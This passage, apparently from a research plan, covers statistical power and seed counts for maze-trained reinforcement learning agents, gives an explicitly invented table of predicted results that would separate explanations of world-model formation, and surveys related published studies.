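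Colas and colleagues recommend running more seeds than the formula gives, because a small pilot study tends to underestimate the spread. In one of their examples, a pilot with 5 seeds could lead an experimenter to choose 7 seeds per condition when 17 are needed. They advise using at least 20 seeds in the pilot. If the true spread in the maze experiment were 0.12, each condition would need 23 seeds, not 11. Since a 20-seed pilot would already use more seeds than the 11 planned per condition, it might be simplest to run 20 seeds in every condition. That would take 160 runs and could detect a difference of about 0.07 if the spread is 0.08.

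The formula also assumes that the results cluster around an average. Nguyen and Reddy found that networks near their threshold either learned to copy or didn't, with little in between. If half the agents in each of two conditions scored 0.15 and half scored 0.60, the standard deviation would be about 0.23, and detecting a difference of 0.10 would take roughly 80 seeds per condition. In that case, it would be better to report the share of agents that respond to the edit at all.

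Eight conditions make 28 possible pairs, and testing them all at the 5% level would probably produce one or two false positives. Correcting for all 28 raises the requirement to 21 seeds. The experimenter can avoid this by naming one main comparison in advance, such as 100 against 100,000 levels in the wide range. Testing whether adding levels has a larger effect in the wide range than in the narrow one also requires 21 seeds if the two effects differ by 0.10, because that comparison combines four uncertain averages.

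The 88 runs would take about 90 billion timesteps. This is less than the 100 billion that Naderi and colleagues used to train a single Crafter agent, although they had a very fast simulator and gave the agent symbols instead of pictures.

### Results that would separate the explanations

All the numbers in this table are invented. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for agents trained on 100 levels and the second is for agents trained on 100,000. Both are for the wide range unless the row names the narrow one. Random edits succeed at a rate of 0.15.

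| Measure | Variety produces a world model | Variety only improves perception | The need for memory is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in new mazes | 45% → 90% | 45% → 70% | 45% → 90% |
| Wall positions read by a probe in repainted mazes | 70% → 90% | 70% → 90% | 70% → 90% |
| Dynamics probe, share of errors removed | 0.10 → 0.70 | 0.10 → 0.25 | 0.10 → 0.70 |
| Intervention success | 0.15 → 0.60 | 0.15 → 0.15 | 0.15 → 0.60 |
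| Intervention success, narrow range | 0.15 → 0.40 | 0.15 → 0.15 | 0.15 → 0.60 |
| Intervention success, 100 layouts with all six distances | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.60 |

If variety only improves perception, agents trained on more levels recognise walls better and succeed more often. The dynamics probe's accuracy may also improve a little, because where a slide ends depends on where the walls are. Only the intervention shows clearly that these agents don't act on an encoded distance.

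The first and last explanations predict the same results for the 100 and 100,000 levels in the wide range, but different results for the condition with 100 layouts and all six distances. If agents in this condition respond to the edit as well as agents with 100,000 levels, the thousands of extra layouts were unnecessary. The result could still be called an effect of variety, but it would depend on the kind of variety rather than the number of levels. Agents would have to remember what they have found out because the sliding distance varies independently of the picture. A result of 0.40 in this condition would suggest that memory and the number of levels both contribute.

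Results from the narrow range are less decisive. Agents there also have to remember the distance, so the improvement should be similar in both ranges if the need for memory causes it. A smaller improvement in the narrow range would favour variety as the explanation, but it could also arise because confusing three squares with four harms the agent's performance less than confusing one with six.

### What published studies have combined

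No published study appears to combine all these parts, though the CoinRun study by Hilton and colleagues came close. This table lists the main studies and the most important control or comparison that each one lacks as a test of whether variety produces a world model:

| Study | What the researchers varied | How they trained the network | What they measured | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
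| *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* | Number of levels, network, random moves | Reward | Scores on new levels | Measurements inside the network |
| Cobbe and colleagues | Number of levels in 16 games | Reward | Scores on new levels | Measurements inside the network |
| Hilton and colleagues | Number of CoinRun levels | Reward | Ratings of features, effects of weight edits | The same edits in agents with few levels |
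| Guez and colleagues | Number of Sokoban puzzles, network | Reward | Scores, effects of extra boxes and time | Tests with extra time for the smaller puzzle sets |
| Raventós and colleagues | Number of regression tasks | Prediction | Match with two ideal solutions | A task with actions |
| Gibson and colleagues | Number of Markov chains | Prediction | Predictions and circuits | A task with actions |
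| *Context and Diversity Matter* | Number and range of environments | Prediction | Prediction error | Agents trained by reward |
| Wang and colleagues | Number and type of decision problems | Imitation | Improvement on new problems | Measurements inside the network |
| Shi and colleagues | Appearance | Prediction | Success in planning, probes | Variation in dynamics |
| Zhu and colleagues | Number and choice of environments | Reward, after other training | Scores in held-out environments | A network without earlier training |
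| Lampinen and colleagues | Number of causal structures | Imitation | Choices in new systems | The same range at every number |
| Langosco and colleagues | Share of levels with a moved coin | Reward | Behaviour when the coin moves | Agents that receive their goal as an input |
| Liu and Borisyuk | How often a shortcut was open | Reward | Encodings at 36 checkpoints | Held-out mazes, equal practice with the shortcut |
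| Simmons-Edler and colleagues | Extra task of reporting position | Reward, with and without the extra task | Linear probes for position | Different numbers of arenas |
| *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* | Length of training | Reward | Probes, effects of activation edits | Different numbers of puzzles |
| Taufeeque and colleagues | Activations and weights of trained networks | Reward | Plans, moves and puzzles solved | Different numbers of puzzles, another network design |
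| Zhang | Network design | Prediction | Probes, effects of shifted activations | Random shifts, different training sets |
| Naderi and colleagues | Length of training, penalty for dying | Reward | Value estimates for edited inputs | The policy's response, different training sets |
| Freeman and colleagues | Share of observations withheld | Reward, with a built-in model | Success of agents trained inside the model | Different numbers of environments |
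| Wijmans and colleagues | Sight and length of memory | Reward | Memory transplants, decoded floor plans | Different numbers of houses with the same coordinates |
| Chen and colleagues | Speed, reward, pursuer and maps | Reward | Linear probes for visibility | Several seeds, the same test pictures for all |
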